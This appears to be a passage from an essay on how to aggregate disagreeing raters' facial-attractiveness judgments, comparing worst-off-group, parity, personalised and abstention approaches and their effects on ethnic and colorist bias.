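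$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_g]$$

In one test, some raters wanted text with a positive tone and others wanted short text, and the trained model produced text that was both. This is encouraging, but those two preferences were compatible. By contrast, a single ranking can't satisfy two groups that disagree about which face should come first.

The rule compares each face's lowest group score. That score is 4 for face X and 5 for face Y, so Y wins whatever the size of the groups.

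| Rule | Group A is 40% of raters | Group A is 60% | Group A is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Y | Y | X |
| Majority vote | Y | X | X |
| Average of a jury with equal seats for A and B | Y | Y | Y |
| Worst-off group | Y | Y | Y |
| Personal ranking | X for A, Y for B | X for A, Y for B | X for A, Y for B |

The worst-off-group rule protects small minorities from being outvoted, but its result depends on how leniently each group scores. If group B scored both faces 2 points higher, its members would still prefer Y by 4 points, but the lowest group score would now be 6 for X and 5 for Y, so X would win. Developers would need to correct for leniency first, which would also discard any real difference in how satisfied the groups are. The result also depends on the number of groups. If every rater counted as a group, one person who hated a face could keep it from ranking first.

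The rule protects groups of raters, who may not be the people most affected. It does not help a dark-skinned applicant if every group of raters gives darker faces lower scores.

### Equal scores for ethnic groups

Danner and colleagues instead tried to remove the raters' ethnic preferences. They trained one network on Chinese labels and another on German ones, then trained a third on features from both, using computer-generated Eurasian faces. They wanted Asian, European and three mixed-race groups to get the same average score at any given age. They give no accuracy or parity figures for the third network, so it is unclear whether the method worked.

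If it did work, the scores would match neither group of raters, nor their average. Suppose the Chinese raters scored Asian women 0.4 points above European women, and the Germans scored European women 0.2 points above Asian women. Giving the two groups equal weight would leave Asian women 0.1 points ahead, but the network's scores would show no gap.

The equal scores would instead reflect the researchers' decision that ethnicity should not affect a group's average. This is a collective decision in Coyne's sense, and many people would support it for a contest or a hiring tool. But the researchers made it without consulting the raters or the people pictured. They also chose to require equal scores only among people of the same age, so the network could still score older people lower.

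### Groups, individuals and shared bias

Choosing raters by demographic group captures only a small part of private taste. From 40 of a person's ratings in the London Set, Higashi's model predicted well how much that person preferred male to female faces, the largest difference between raters. But the same information identified the person's group, out of four defined by sex and sexual orientation, only 33% of the time, against 25% by chance. In two other face datasets, Higashi could hardly recover raters' race, sex or age from their judgments.

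The composition of a rater pool still matters for an average label, because averaging cancels differences between individuals but not between groups. However, a developer can't learn much about any one user from a balanced pool.

Personalisation can reduce the effect of a shared bias without removing it. Suppose 80% of an app's users would choose the lighter-skinned of two otherwise identical people. A single score trained on their choices would rank the lighter-skinned person first for everyone. Personal models that perfectly predicted each user's choice would rank the darker-skinned person first for 20% of users but still second for the rest, and each user would see a feed that confirms their existing preference.

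Choosing a jury from the affected group may not help either. In Add Health, Black interviewers penalised African features more than White interviewers did, so a jury of Black interviewers would probably have penalised them more. People who want a score free of colorism have to specify that standard themselves, because the ratings don't contain it.

Personal models also create a record of each user's taste. Higashi released code and overall results but withheld individual raters' profiles because someone could misuse them in hiring or surveillance. A dating app that learns whom its users find attractive would hold similar profiles, linked to the users' names.

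### Producing no score

A developer can also decide not to score attractiveness. The work of Davani and colleagues makes it possible to abstain only when predicted disagreement is high. This works for faces that raters disagree about, but it would not protect people whom nearly everyone scores low because of a shared prejudice, since the model would be most confident about those scores.

The alternative is not to score attractiveness. The terms of *MEBeauty* already rule out commercial use. Many products could do without such a score, since a photo app can check for blur or poor lighting without judging the person, and a recruiter doesn't need to know how attractive raters would find an applicant. But without ratings and models of them, researchers couldn't measure the biases they contain.

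The reward models that Mannering and colleagues tested favoured attractive faces, even though nobody had trained them to score attractiveness. A developer who drops an attractiveness score therefore still has to test whether the remaining scores depend on looks.
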